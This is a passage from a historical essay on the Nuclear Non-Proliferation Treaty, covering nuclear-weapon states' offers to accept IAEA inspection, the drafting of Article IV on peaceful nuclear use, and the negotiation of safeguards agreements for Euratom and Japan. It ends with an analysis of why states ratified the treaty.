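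This was somewhat exaggerated. The Euratom countries would be bound by treaty and could not choose which peaceful activities to declare, whereas the United States would be making a promise and deciding for itself which activities it covered.

Johnson announced the offer on 2 December 1967, while NATO was still divided over the wording of Article III. He said that when safeguards under the treaty came into effect, the United States would accept the Agency's safeguards on all its nuclear activities except "those with direct national security significance". Fred Mulley, the British disarmament minister, made a similar offer two days later. The offers covered ordinary power stations and fuel factories. Each government would decide which of its activities fell under the exception.

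The United States was not taking much of a risk, since the Agency already applied safeguards at the Yankee power station in Massachusetts.

Public reactions were warm. Brandt called the announcement "a significant step in the direction of equality and mutuality of controls", and Saragat welcomed it at once. The Japanese had welcomed the plan when Scoville's team described it in November, and their Foreign Ministry later counted the offers as a considerable success for Japan's argument.

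The offer had a smaller effect on the negotiations. Fisher hoped the speech would soften the West German and Italian positions in time for the NATO meeting on 6 December, but at that meeting the West German ambassador asked for an assurance that safeguards would be "reciprocal and non-discriminatory", and Italy kept its reservations. The offer did prompt Kiesinger's friendly letter to Johnson.

Kiesinger wrote that nobody could expect the Soviet Union to follow the American example, but suggested that it could at least agree to let the Agency verify Euratom's safeguards. He was using the Soviet refusal to argue for the arrangement that Bonn already wanted. The American offer also made it harder for the United States to abandon Article III. When State Department officials proposed doing so later in December, ACDA replied that the president had now made a public commitment and that worldwide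 safeguards would in time put pressure on the Soviets to accept inspection themselves.

Goldschmidt thought the offers were mostly a psychological gesture. He compared a nuclear-weapon state to a traveller who can choose which of his suitcases customs officials examine. He also doubted that the Agency would spend much money or manpower on inspections with no practical value. The Soviet Union had said it would not follow suit under any circumstances, he noted, which further reduced the offers' significance.

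The comparison is fair to the national security exception. It is a little unfair on the commercial point, because a fuel factory on the American list ran some of the same risk of losing secrets as a West German one, though only if inspectors actually came.

### How many plants the Agency inspects

The promises took a decade or more to become agreements. Britain's came into force in 1978 and the United States' in 1980. France, still outside the treaty, followed in 1981. The Soviet Union told the United Nations in 1982 that it would open some of its civil plants, and its agreement came into force in 1985. China's followed in 1989. ACDA had been right that Moscow would eventually accept inspection, but the Soviets accepted it voluntarily, not as an obligation under Article III.

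As *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (2022) describes, under all five agreements the state offers facilities and the Agency chooses among them. The state can also remove a facility from its list later. The American list has usually contained more than 200 facilities, but the Agency has inspected only a few at a time, and in recent years mainly one plutonium store in South Carolina. It inspects about a dozen facilities across the five states, and has more than 1,300 facilities and other locations under safeguards worldwide.

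Goldschmidt's prediction about manpower was therefore right. An American fuel company on the list can expect to go years without an inspection, while inspectors routinely visit its Japanese competitor. The unequal burden that Brandt complained of remains, but it has not kept Japan or Germany from building large nuclear industries.

The Agency has tended to choose plants where inspection serves some further purpose. Inspecting Urenco's British enrichment plant at Capenhurst, for example, meant that the company's plants in Britain, the Netherlands and Germany were treated alike. Another purpose has been to verify the American undertaking not to reuse material left over from weapons. In 1993 President Clinton offered to put plutonium and highly enriched uranium that the American military no longer needed under the Agency's safeguards, and from 1994 inspectors checked about 12 tonnes of it at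 Oak Ridge, Hanford and Rocky Flats.

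## What did Article IV offer in return?

Article IV addressed governments' need for fuel and reactors, which the Agency's inspections of American power stations did nothing to meet. In its first paragraph, the parties agree that nothing in the treaty affects their "inalienable right" to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Text of the Treaty*). In the second, they promise to help each other with equipment, materials and information. States without nuclear weapons proposed much of this wording, and the superpowers weakened it before accepting it.

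### From a "duty" to a promise to cooperate

In April 1967 Henry Owen wrote to Rusk about the non-nuclear countries' "fear of being frozen indefinitely into second class status". He suggested, among other remedies, assuring them that peaceful nuclear technology would be available. Burr (2018) published his memorandum with other declassified American papers in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*. The papers show that Washington wanted to save a separate article on peaceful uses as a later concession, but the Soviets persuaded the American negotiators to put it into the draft of 24 August 1967. Shaker (1980), who had been a member of Egypt's delegation in Geneva, writes in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* that this version gave the parties a right to take part in the exchange of information between countries, but not of equipment or fuel.

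On 18 September the Mexican delegation circulated several amendments, and its ambassador, Jorge Castañeda, formally presented them the next day. A telegram from the American mission in Geneva to the U.S. Department of State contains the text. Under the amendments, parties in a position to help would have "the duty to contribute, according to their ability" to nuclear industry, especially in countries without nuclear weapons.

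The American delegation told Washington that the amendments raised problems but were also an opportunity, because many non-aligned governments were waiting to see whether the superpowers would change anything in their draft. Foster described the amendments to Rusk as "the fall-back for which we have been preparing".

Neither superpower would accept a duty to contribute, though. Fisher and Roshchin agreed on this on 2 October, but Roshchin was keen to find other wording that would satisfy the Mexicans. Later that month Fisher showed Castañeda the revised article. Castañeda asked whether states in a position to do so could at least promise that they "shall contribute". Fisher wanted "cooperate", and Castañeda did not object, so under the treaty these states "shall also cooperate in contributing" to peaceful uses. A government with a duty to contribute would break the treaty by giving nothing,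 whereas one that only has to cooperate can probably comply with a modest programme of its own choosing.

Other delegations asked for more after the complete draft appeared in January 1968. Spain wanted the promised information to cover "the entire technology of reactors and fuels", according to the U.S. State Department history. The final treaty did not include that wording, which would naturally have included enrichment and reprocessing.

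Nigeria was more successful. Its delegate pointed out that a right to take part in an exchange is worth little if the countries with the knowledge have not promised to share it. He proposed that the parties "undertake to facilitate" the exchange. The Americans at first saw no need for this and said that any such obligation would have to be general. In May they added the Nigerian phrase to the existing text, and their representative told the General Assembly's First Committee that sharing was now a "commitment to action" by the nuclear powers and anyone else able to contribute.

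The last changes came during that debate in New York. *Report of the Representative of Mexico, Ambassador Alfonso García Robles* (García Robles, 1968) records that the Latin American countries drew up amendments together and that the superpowers accepted some of them. According to the National Security Archive, Washington had tried to prevent further Mexican amendments at this stage but only partly succeeded. Suggestions from Africa and Latin America produced the closing words of Article IV, about "due consideration for the needs of the developing areas of the world". But the final text left out a Mexican proposal to add a right of "access" to the right to participate.

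### Italy's request for guaranteed fuel

Italy was an industrial country with too little domestic coal and oil and little room to expand its hydroelectric power. Shaker adds that Italians remembered how hard it had been to get German coal during the Second World War. Nuclear power would reduce Italy's oil imports but make the country dependent on its suppliers of enriched uranium. Of the four power reactors Italy had built by 1978, three were American designs that ran on enriched uranium.

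In August 1967 Italy's foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, proposed that the nuclear-weapon states transfer agreed amounts of fissionable material to non-nuclear states for peaceful use. The scheme also included a United Nations fund to support nuclear projects. Delegates in Geneva praised it but never seriously examined it. Fanfani was asking the superpowers to give up part of their military stocks and set up an international business while they were still struggling to finish the treaty.

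On 20 February 1968 the Italian delegation proposed a simpler addition, a paragraph to assure the supply of nuclear materials and equipment for peaceful purposes. Its representative argued that unless non-nuclear states could rely on access to raw materials at all times, the good intentions in Article IV would have little practical effect. India, Pakistan and Tanzania were among the states that supported the proposal.

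The Americans answered in March that the treaty already covered the point, because the promise to cooperate would include supplying nuclear materials and the third paragraph of Article III protected international trade in them. The reply was weak because that paragraph restrains inspectors but does not oblige anyone to sell fuel, and the promise to cooperate does not specify what a supplier must deliver.

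Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, was more candid with the Senate Armed Services Committee. He said that parties would have to cooperate only as far as they were in a position to, and that "reciprocity may well be a factor" in what they did. The United States wanted to decide case by case what it sold and on what terms, which is probably the main reason Italy did not get an unconditional guarantee.

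Italy got two smaller concessions. The superpowers added "equipment" and "materials" to the exchange that Article IV promises, and the American representative acknowledged that Italy had pressed for this. A few days earlier, the sponsors of the General Assembly's resolution commending the treaty had added that signatories "will be able to acquire" nuclear materials and equipment. This wording is close to what Italy had asked for, but it is in the preamble of a resolution that does not bind suppliers.

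### Which promises bind

The opening of Article IV, "Nothing in this Treaty shall be interpreted as affecting the inalienable right", preserves a right that the parties assumed they already had, rather than creating one. At a conference of non-nuclear states in September 1968, the Romanian delegate called this right part of national sovereignty. The clause is a binding rule for interpreting the rest of the treaty, so no government can cite the NPT as a reason why another may not build a power station, but the clause does not require anybody to help build one.

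The words "without discrimination" also appear in this first paragraph, where they apply to the right to develop nuclear energy. Romania wanted to add "on a basis of equality" but dropped the proposal after Canada's representative said the two phrases meant the same thing. The second paragraph, on exchange, has no such phrase, so a supplier that sells to one treaty member and not to another does not clearly break the article.

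States must also exercise the right "in conformity with Articles I and II", in which they promise not to spread or acquire nuclear explosives. Brazil twice proposed an exception for explosives with a civil purpose, but the superpowers would not consider it. The phrase does not mention Article III, an omission that became important later.

In the second paragraph of Article IV, "undertake to facilitate" creates a legal obligation, but it applies to the "fullest possible" exchange and specifies no quantities, prices, deadlines or technologies. Canada understood that the parties had not agreed to unlimited gifts and that both sides would share the work. A government would breach the treaty if it refused all nuclear cooperation with treaty members for no reason, but not if it turned down a particular sale. It only has to take developing countries' needs into account.

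The non-nuclear states also wanted a share in any civil technology from weapons research, which diplomats called "spin-off". West Germany and Switzerland asked for a binding commitment, and Nigeria drafted one, but the treaty included sharing only as a principle in the preamble. This may have mattered little, since Rusk called the industrial spin-off "infinitesimal" and Sweden's representative said her country's experience with reactors showed no need for knowledge gained from making weapons.

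### Inspection as a condition of supply

Two paragraphs of Article III connect this offer to inspection. One of them, paragraph 3, requires safeguards to comply with Article IV and not to hamper a country's development or international trade in nuclear material and equipment. A government that finds an inspection too intrusive can therefore base its complaint on the treaty itself. The Americans had asked for language of this kind in August 1967, and the Soviets accepted its substance within days. When Roshchin presented the complete draft in January 1968, he told the committee that control should not mean interference in a state's domestic affairs.

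Article III's second paragraph, which bans nuclear exports without safeguards, works in the suppliers' favour. It limits Article IV, because even the "fullest possible" exchange has to take place under inspection. A member that kept the inspectors out would lose its foreign supplies.

The rule also protected suppliers from each other, because no party could win an order by not requiring inspections, as Britain had in the 1950s. France stayed outside the treaty and could have sold without inspections, but Goldschmidt notes that it told the United Nations it would behave exactly like the states that signed.

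Belgium also feared that the export rule would cut off its American fuel if Euratom's talks with the Agency failed. Article IV would have been little help, since its general promise to facilitate exchange could hardly override an explicit ban on unsafeguarded exports. Italy ran the same risk, which made its failure to get a guarantee of fuel more serious.

### The right to enrich and reprocess

Article IV does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, the two processes that can supply either a reactor or a bomb. The West German government took this to mean that both were allowed. Goldschmidt writes that, from the standpoint of West Germany, Japan and Italy, the treaty forbids a nuclear explosion, "but everything not prohibited is allowed". That included every stage of making and reprocessing fuel. Brandt had told the West German parliament in April 1967 that he would accept nothing that hindered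 peaceful use, because the country's future as a modern industrial state depended on it.

West Germany had a reason to want this reading. When it joined the Western European Union, a defence pact, in 1954, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised not to make nuclear weapons. His letter, annexed to the pact's treaty, also ruled out producing plutonium or enriching uranium above 2.1 per cent. According to Goldschmidt, the West German government held that Article IV cancelled those limits. In March 1970, in the week the NPT entered into force, West Germany signed the agreement with Britain and the Netherlands that led to Urenco. No other member of the pact objected.

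American negotiators knew that the Europeans read the article this way. Bunn writes that for Brandt and others the right included enriching uranium and separating plutonium, and that telling the Germans they could do neither was "out of the question" if they were to join. The export rule in Article III also fits this reading. It provides for non-nuclear states to import equipment for producing and processing special fissionable material, and requires only that the material be under safeguards. An ordinary reactor also produces plutonium, so the phrase does not prove that the drafters had enrichment plants in mind, but they would probably have worded the rule differently if they had meant to outlaw such plants.

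A group of American critics reads Article IV more narrowly. *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (Sokolski 2010) collects their arguments. Henry Sokolski, who runs a non-proliferation research centre in Washington, starts from the article's phrase "in conformity with Articles I and II". He argues that a state that refused inspection would implicitly be breaking Article II, so the right to peaceful nuclear energy must depend on Article III as well. The treaty's members listed all three articles when they reaffirmed the right at their 2000 review conference.

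Sokolski then argues that safeguards have to reveal a diversion early enough for other governments to stop the bomb. With separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, there may be too little time. He also writes that the Agency loses track of many bombs' worth of material every year at the fuel plants it inspects. He concludes that the treaty should not protect an activity as "peaceful" if nobody can safeguard it effectively, and he doubts that money-losing plants are among the benefits of nuclear energy that members agreed to share.

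His factual point is serious, as the Karlsruhe group's own figures for breeder fuel had shown. But the group's work weakens his legal argument. West German scientists were designing inspections for reprocessing plants while diplomats were finishing the treaty, so it is hard to believe their government had agreed to do without such plants. Article III also requires states to accept safeguards on all their peaceful activities, but it does not make the right to an activity depend on how well the safeguards work.

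Christopher Ford, a former American official who also contributed to Sokolski's volume, concedes that the text of Article IV does not exclude the broader reading. He thinks the negotiating record does not support it, but that is hard to reconcile with Bunn's account. His better argument is that a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons would defeat its own purpose if it entitled every member to the plants that make weapon material. This is a good reason for governments to agree on new limits, but it is weaker evidence that they had agreed on such limits in 1968.

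The critics are right that Article IV does not oblige exporters to provide any particular technology. Robert Zarate, another contributor, concludes that importers therefore have no right to receive it. The United States acted on the same view from the start. According to Burr, it publicly accepted reprocessing under safeguards as a peaceful use while working with European allies to keep centrifuge technology secret.

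The official position of the United States has separated the question of whether it must supply enrichment and reprocessing technology from the question of whether other states have a right to develop it. Ford spoke for the United States at the 2005 review conference. In 2006, Sokolski told a congressional subcommittee that Ford's superiors had let him say that the country had no duty to supply this technology to anyone. Sokolski thought Ford might also have wanted to deny that states had a right to develop it themselves, but the US government did not approve that.

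In practice, some states have had more freedom under Article IV than others. In 1988 the United States confirmed Japan's right to reprocess plutonium. Iran has long claimed a right to enrich uranium under Article IV. Its 2015 agreement with six powers did not dispute this claim but tightly restricted its enrichment. Burr concludes that what Article IV covers has depended partly on political judgements, such as whether a country has ever tried to build a weapon.

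### Peaceful explosions

Under Article V, the nuclear-weapon states would carry out peaceful nuclear explosions for non-nuclear states at low cost, to compensate them for giving up their own. Mexico had proposed this article too. Neither Fisher nor Roshchin was enthusiastic, but Roshchin thought they should include it because the Mexicans wanted to help them. García Robles reported that Argentina and Brazil still would not support a treaty that banned peaceful explosions.

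No country ever used the treaty's offer of peaceful nuclear explosions. Committees and conferences studied the technical and legal questions between 1970 and 1975, but the United States stopped its civil tests in 1973, and India's "peaceful" nuclear explosion the next year looked to most governments like a weapons test. Cleaning up the radioactive debris would also have made nuclear excavation more expensive than excavation with ordinary explosives.

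Sokolski argues that if governments could let Article V lapse once its benefits turned out to be negative, they could also read Article IV more strictly where making nuclear fuel is dangerous and unprofitable. But Article V lapsed without a dispute because no state asked for an explosion, whereas Australia, Canada, South Africa, Jordan, Iran and Argentina all declined when President George W. Bush called in 2004 for states without fuel-making plants to give up making nuclear fuel.

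## How did the later negotiations limit what inspectors could do?

Article III required states to accept safeguards "as set forth in an agreement" with the IAEA, but no such agreement existed when the treaty opened for signature in July 1968. Negotiations that had not yet begun would determine how often inspectors came and which parts of a plant they saw, so a West German fuel company, for example, could not know how many inspectors to expect.

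### Signing without ratifying

The treaty bound a government only once it ratified, which usually needed a vote in parliament. Under Article III, a state that held back did not have to open talks with the IAEA until the day it ratified. It could sign, help write the inspection rules as a member of the IAEA, and decline to ratify if it disliked the result. Bunn thinks this gave Euratom's members enough leverage to protect Euratom's position.

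His account needs a correction, because he writes that all of them except France signed on 1 July 1968. None of them did, according to the Dutch government's treaty record, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Denmark and Ireland signed that day, but they joined Euratom only in 1973. The dates for the states that bargained hardest were these:

| State | Signed the NPT | Ratified it | Signed a safeguards agreement | Agreement in force |
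|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | 14 August 1968 | 2 May 1975 | 5 April 1973 | 21 February 1977 |
| Belgium | 20 August 1968 | 2 May 1975 | 5 April 1973 | 21 February 1977 |
| Netherlands | 20 August 1968 | 2 May 1975 | 5 April 1973 | 21 February 1977 |
| Italy | 28 January 1969 | 2 May 1975 | 5 April 1973 | 21 February 1977 |
| West Germany | 28 November 1969 | 2 May 1975 | 5 April 1973 | 21 February 1977 |
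| Japan | 3 February 1970 | 8 June 1976 | 4 March 1977 | 2 December 1977 |

West Germany withheld its signature for almost 17 months, and then its ratification for more than five years. Canada and Sweden also had nuclear industries, but they ratified in January 1969 and January 1970, before anyone had drafted the new rules.

### The Safeguards Committee

In April 1970 the Agency's Board set up a Safeguards Committee, open to every member state, to work out what the agreements should contain. The committee had to work quickly because 63 non-nuclear states had ratified by March 1971, and most of them needed an agreement by the end of February 1972, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *Ready for negotiation* (1971). Nearly 50 states took part in 82 meetings between June 1970 and March 1971, and they settled every difficult point without a vote.

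*Safeguards*, by West Germany's representative in Vienna (Ungerer 1971), describes the camps in the negotiations. One group of states had ratified, had little nuclear industry and wanted a quick result. Some of their allies would have been content to apply the Agency's existing rules. The states with large nuclear industries had signed but made ratification depend on a satisfactory safeguards agreement. Those outside Euratom also wanted the same treatment as its members. States that had not signed wanted assurance that they would not have to pay for inspecting those that had.

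Ungerer openly acknowledged the threat behind the talks, writing that failure would have impeded ratification in a number of countries or made it impossible. His account supports Bunn's view of the leverage, even though he negotiated on the other side of the bargain.

The negotiations were still friendly. Peter Kelly, a British delegate whose recollections appeared alongside Ungerer's, once received a draft marked with its author's initials and what he took to be the time it was finished, 8.10 in the morning. The British handed over a counter-draft the next morning, marked 6.35.

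The committee produced INFCIRC/153, a model that the Board told the director general to use in negotiating with each state. Ungerer's list of gains is long:

- Inspectors would normally go only to agreed strategic points.
- Each type of plant would have a maximum amount of routine inspection.
- The Agency would check the findings of a state's own accounting system and would not build a second one.
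- A good national or regional system would count in favour of fewer inspections.

The text also included the protections for commercial secrets and the right to refuse an inspector. Ungerer concluded that his side's fears of discrimination had largely faded. He thought they could disappear entirely once the nuclear-weapon states had put their civil material under safeguards and the Agency had shown how it would behave in practice.

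Kratzer, an American official who took part, stressed that the industrial states had not removed the Agency's right to verify independently whatever a state reported. A finding that nobody had diverted material would therefore rest on objective evidence and not on the word of the inspected party. He defended the use of national accounts on practical grounds, since keeping the accounts itself would have cost the Agency more money than it had and required its staff to intrude further into the plants. I. P. Morokhov, the Soviet governor on the Board, praised the same combination of national systems and independent checks, although Gromyko had complained four years earlier that the Agency would only be checking papers.

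The committee also decided that safeguards would stay in the Agency's regular budget, but that the poorer members' share of the cost would in practice remain at about its 1971 level.

Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company was more cautious. He wanted safeguards to deter diversion through statistics and national accounts, without "Big Brother's watch over everybody's shoulder", and he thought that most of his principles were in the text. But he reported that delegates had not always understood the agreed wording in the same way. Those differences became important after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and former inspectors publicly questioned the Agency's safeguards. ACDA then obtained a detailed review of how the negotiators had arrived at the document. The review was finished in 1984 and stayed classified until 1996, according to *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997).

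### Keeping the accounts

Under the model agreement, inspectors rely mainly on material accountancy, which resembles stocktaking in a warehouse, and use seals and cameras in support. The IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)* sets out the required reports, and the definitions in Japan's agreement with the IAEA supply the remaining details.

1. **Areas.** Each plant forms one or more "material balance areas". Staff must be able to measure everything that enters or leaves an area and to take stock of what is inside.
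2. **Opening stock.** Within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement takes effect, the state reports all the nuclear material it has to put under safeguards. The Agency compiles a single inventory from this, wherever the material came from.
3. **Flows.** The operator measures and records each batch that arrives or leaves, along with plutonium formed in a reactor, waste and accidental losses. The state reports the changes within 30 days of the end of each month.
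4. **Stocktaking.** At intervals the operator measures what is physically there, and the state sends the result within 30 days.
5. **Comparison.** The accountants subtract the measured stock from the stock that the books predict. The difference is "material unaccounted for".

Suppose a plant starts a period with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 500, ships 480 and measures 3 in its waste. If it then finds 216.2 kilograms on the site, the result is

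$$\text{unaccounted for} = (200 + 500 - 480 - 3) - 216.2 = 0.8\ \text{kilograms}$$

A gap of 0.8 kilograms does not prove theft, because material sticks to pipes and every measurement has an error. In its formal conclusion for each area, the Agency therefore states both the missing amount and the limits of accuracy. If measurement error could easily account for one kilogram, a gap of 0.8 kilograms is unremarkable, but a gap of 8 kilograms would need an explanation.

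A small gap in the accounts does not prove that an operator is honest, because one who under-reported deliveries could remove the surplus and still balance the books. So the Agency's inspectors do more than check the arithmetic. They can take duplicate samples, watch instruments being calibrated, use their own equipment, and compare what one plant says it shipped with what the next one received.

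If the Board finds that the Agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion, it may report the matter to the UN Security Council without proving that a diversion took place. The Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

The state does most of the accounting for nuclear material. It must maintain the accounting system, and the Agency must make full use of that system. When deciding how much to inspect, the Agency also considers how independent the system is of the plant operators and how promptly the reports arrive. A government could therefore reduce the number of inspections by keeping better records. This was useful to West Germany and Japan, but much less useful to a country with few trained staff.

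Full safeguards begin only when uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. They therefore don't cover mines and ore mills, although the state must report certain exports and imports of less refined material. A state can also ask to exempt some material from safeguards, up to a total of, for example, one kilogram of plutonium or ten tonnes of natural uranium.

The treaty's exception for submarine fuel also has a procedure. A state that wants to use material for a military purpose other than explosives must inform the Agency and show that it has not promised to keep that material for peaceful use. Safeguards then stop while the material is used for that purpose. The Agency learns the material's total quantity and composition, but it has no say over the military activity and no right to classified information about it.

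### Where inspectors can go

The model agreement provides for ad hoc, routine and special inspections, which give inspectors very different access. Ad hoc inspections are mainly for checking the initial report, and at this stage inspectors can go wherever the report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates there is nuclear material.

In the routine inspections that follow, the IAEA's text confines inspectors to the plant's records and to the strategic points listed in the Subsidiary Arrangements. The Agency and the state negotiate these arrangements, which set out in detail how the agreement will be applied. Until the arrangements specify the strategic points, inspectors keep their broader ad hoc access, so a government that drags out the talks leaves its companies more exposed. Imai saw that the arrangements could easily change the meaning of the principles the committee had adopted.

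The Agency can ask for a special inspection if a state reports an unusual loss, or if routine inspections and the state's explanations do not give it enough information. Such an inspection can go beyond the strategic points, but only after consultation and with the state's agreement. If the state refuses, the dispute can go to the Board or to arbitration. The Board can also call for immediate action if it considers this essential and urgent. This was a considerable power in principle, but the Agency had to suspect something before it could use it. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 exposed the weakness of a system built around declared material.

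The new rules were stricter than the old ones in one respect. The model agreement cut the minimum notice for a routine visit from a week to 24 hours for plants and stores with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and allowed some routine inspections without any warning.

### The ceilings in paragraph 80

Paragraph 80 limits the working time that the Agency can spend on routine inspection, whereas the old rules limited the number of visits. This time is measured in man-days. A man-day is a day on which one inspector has access to a plant for up to eight hours, and a man-year is 300 man-days.

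The ceilings for fuel plants depend on *E*, the plant's stock or yearly throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is greater. The definition largely repeats the earlier one:

| Material | Effective kilograms |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | Weight in kilograms |
| Uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more | Weight × enrichment² |
| Uranium between 0.5 and 1 per cent, including natural uranium | Weight × 0.0001 |
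| Uranium at 0.5 per cent or less, and thorium | Weight × 0.00005 |

A plant with five effective kilograms of nuclear material or less gets at most one routine inspection a year. Above that, the formula for the maximum depends on the type of plant.

Every reactor, whatever its size, adds 50 man-days, or one sixth of a man-year, to the yearly maximum for inspections. A power reactor with 80 tonnes of uranium enriched to 3 per cent has 80,000 × 0.03², or 72, effective kilograms in its fresh fuel alone. Under INFCIRC/66, inspectors would have had access to it at all times because it exceeded the old limit of 60. The fixed allowance was therefore a substantial gain for the owners of large power stations.

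**A factory making low-enriched fuel.** If it processes 400 tonnes of uranium a year at 3 per cent, *E* is 400,000 × 0.03², or 360. The ceiling is one third of a man-year plus 0.4 man-days for each effective kilogram:

$$100 + 0.4 \times 360 = 244\ \text{man-days}$$

**A plutonium plant.** For plants with plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the ceiling is 30 times the square root of *E*. A plant handling three tonnes of plutonium a year would have

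$$30 \times \sqrt{3000} \approx 1{,}643\ \text{man-days}$$

or about five and a half man-years. Keeping one inspector on the site around the clock takes three eight-hour shifts a day, or 1,095 man-days a year, so the Agency could do that and have a third of its allowance left. For small plutonium plants the ceiling never falls below 450 man-days. That minimum applies up to 225 effective kilograms.

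The formulas allow more inspection time for material that is closer to being usable in a bomb. The fuel factory handles more than a hundred times as much material by weight as the plutonium plant, but gets less than a sixth of the inspection time.

The square root favours large plants, though, because four times as much plutonium only doubles the ceiling on inspection. In the Karlsruhe simulations, a batch with eight times as much plutonium had about five times the uncertainty in its accounts. If those two batches were the yearly throughputs of two plants, the ceilings would be 450 and 972 man-days, little more than double. So the biggest plants, where several kilograms could disappear within the measurement error, get the least inspection per kilogram. Imai wondered whether the committee would have written the paragraphs on inspection frequency differently with more time.

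These figures are maximums, and the Agency has to keep routine inspection to the minimum that works. But according to Kratzer, it can pool the allowance for all plants of one type, so it would have 500 man-days to distribute among ten reactors. A state that thinks the inspectors are focusing too much on one plant can ask for consultations. The ceilings do not apply to special inspections.

### Euratom's agreement

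The model was written for single states, and Ungerer warned that it would need adapting for Euratom, whose members had given the Community important powers over safeguards. The Community's Council of Ministers authorised the negotiations on 20 December 1971 (*Agreement on Safeguards Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, 1973). The parties signed in Brussels on 5 April 1973 (Centre for International Law, *1973 Agreement Between Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands*, 2019).

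The IAEA's *Agreement Between the Kingdom of Belgium, the Kingdom of Denmark*, known as INFCIRC/193, lists seven non-nuclear states, Euratom and the Agency. Denmark and Ireland were among the seven because they had joined the Community that January. France had a seat on the Council but is not listed. In 1968 it had objected that the treaty concerned only the members interested in it, and the agreement accommodated that position. The Agency gained no right to inspect French plants, where Euratom's own inspectors continued to work.

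In the other countries, Euratom filled the role that a state's accounting system has in the model. The Agency checks Euratom's findings and makes its own measurements. Under a protocol, the Agency can do much of this by observing Euratom's inspectors, but it can also carry out its own inspections. This was close to Fisher's picture of bookkeepers and outside accountants. West Germany got the verification of Euratom's system that Moscow had refused to write into the treaty, but not the paper-only version that Fisher suspected it wanted.

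The five governments waited two more years and deposited their ratifications together on 2 May 1975. West Germany attached a declaration, which the UN Treaty Series reproduces in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. The declaration stated that safeguards would not put the country's nuclear industry at a disadvantage in international competition, and stressed the "vital importance" of the American and British offers to accept inspection. The German text calls these points *Voraussetzungen*, or preconditions, while the British government's translation uses the milder word "understanding".

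According to the Japanese Foreign Ministry, the United States proposed in November 1972 that the Agency inspect American civil plants, on the condition that Japan and West Germany undergo equivalent inspections under the treaty. If West Germany had refused to ratify the treaty, its companies could therefore have missed out on the equal treatment they wanted.

When Italy ratified the treaty, it tried to gain a further concession by declaring that the ban on peaceful nuclear explosives would lapse if anyone invented a device that differed from a weapon. The United States replied in August that Italy was bound by all the treaty's terms "without exception". A declaration at this stage could record a government's views, but it could not replace earlier bargaining.

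The agreement took effect on 21 February 1977. Article III allowed 18 months from the start of talks, which had to begin no later than the day the five states ratified the treaty. Even counting from that day, they were more than three months late, but the "guillotine" they had feared in 1967 was never applied.

### Japan asks for the same

When Japan signed the treaty in February 1970, it announced that its safeguards agreement must not leave it substantially worse off than other parties, especially the Euratom countries. In an internal paper of January 1975, the Japanese Foreign Ministry called equality in peaceful uses the point Japan had emphasised most.

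The ministry reasoned that formal talks with the Agency would start the 18-month clock, so it held "preliminary negotiations" instead, with the Agency's approval. In November 1973, seven months after Euratom signed, the two sides agreed in principle that the Agency would use the same method and the same amount of inspection in Japan as in Euratom's countries.

Japan had to earn this by organising a system comparable to Euratom's. Euratom had a professional inspectorate separate from the companies it inspected, and the model agreement required much less of a single state. Japan's agreement, INFCIRC/255, therefore describes a "National System of Safeguards" with independent verification, government inspectors and sanctions. The Agency checks that system's findings, including by taking its own measurements, and must take "due account" of how effective the system is. Where the model allows "representatives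 of the State" to accompany the Agency's staff on a visit, Japan's agreement refers to "Japan's inspectors". The ceilings on routine inspection are the same as in the model.

Japan ratified in June 1976, and its agreement took effect on 2 December 1977, six days before the 18 months would have run out.

Inspection terms cannot explain the whole delay, because Japan had the promise of parity more than two and a half years before it ratified. The government also said publicly that the nuclear powers should first make progress on disarmament. Declassified papers point to opposition inside the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, where some members wanted Japan to have its own nuclear weapons. According to The Japan Times' *Japan refused to promise NPT passage in '73 statement with U.S* (2008), American officials proposed that the joint US-Japan statement of August 1973 include a promise to ratify.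 The Japanese refused, citing opposition from some of the party's lawmakers.

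## Why did they accept in the end?

In November 1973 the Agency promised Japan the same treatment as Euratom's countries, but Japan took until June 1976 to ratify the treaty. Better inspection terms were evidently not enough. Memoirs and later scholarship suggest six reasons why states accepted Article III, and each implies something that can be checked:

| Reason for accepting | What should follow if it is right |
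|---|---|
| Access to nuclear technology | States that want technology join, and states that refuse go without |
| Dependence on American fuel | States ratify when their supplies are in doubt |
| Assurance about rivals | States insist on inspection of their rivals, and stay out if a rival does |
| Alliance protection and superpower pressure | Allies join, sooner when a superpower pushes them, and states without allies hold back |
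| An inspection burden already bargained down | States ratify soon after they get their terms |
| Habit | States already under inspection join first and object least |

Eight states provide a rough test. All of them bought reactors, fuel or both from abroad, but some joined the treaty and others refused, so the need for foreign supplies cannot by itself explain their decisions.

| State | Nuclear-armed ally | Inspection before the treaty | Outcome |
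|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | United States | All civil material, by Euratom | Signed 1969, ratified 1975 |
| Italy | United States | All civil material, by Euratom | Signed 1969, ratified 1975 |
| Japan | United States | Almost all material, by the Agency | Signed 1970, ratified 1976 |
| South Korea | United States | Items supplied from abroad | Signed 1968, ratified 1975 |
| Sweden | None | Items supplied from abroad | Signed 1968, ratified 1970 |
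| Switzerland | None | Items supplied from abroad | Signed 1969, ratified 1977 |
| Brazil | United States | Items supplied from abroad | Refused, then joined in 1998 |
| India | None | Some items supplied from abroad | Never joined |

Habit is the weakest of the six explanations, because the three states with the most inspection before the treaty were among the slowest to ratify. Existing inspections helped Japanese officials argue that the treaty would change little, but that argument answered an objection rather than giving Japan a reason to join.

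### West Germany signs without an American push

West Germany signed in November 1969, a few weeks after Willy Brandt became chancellor. American pressure can't explain the date, because President Nixon had ordered his officials that February not to press other governments to sign or ratify. *The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney, 2020) shows this from the declassified directive.

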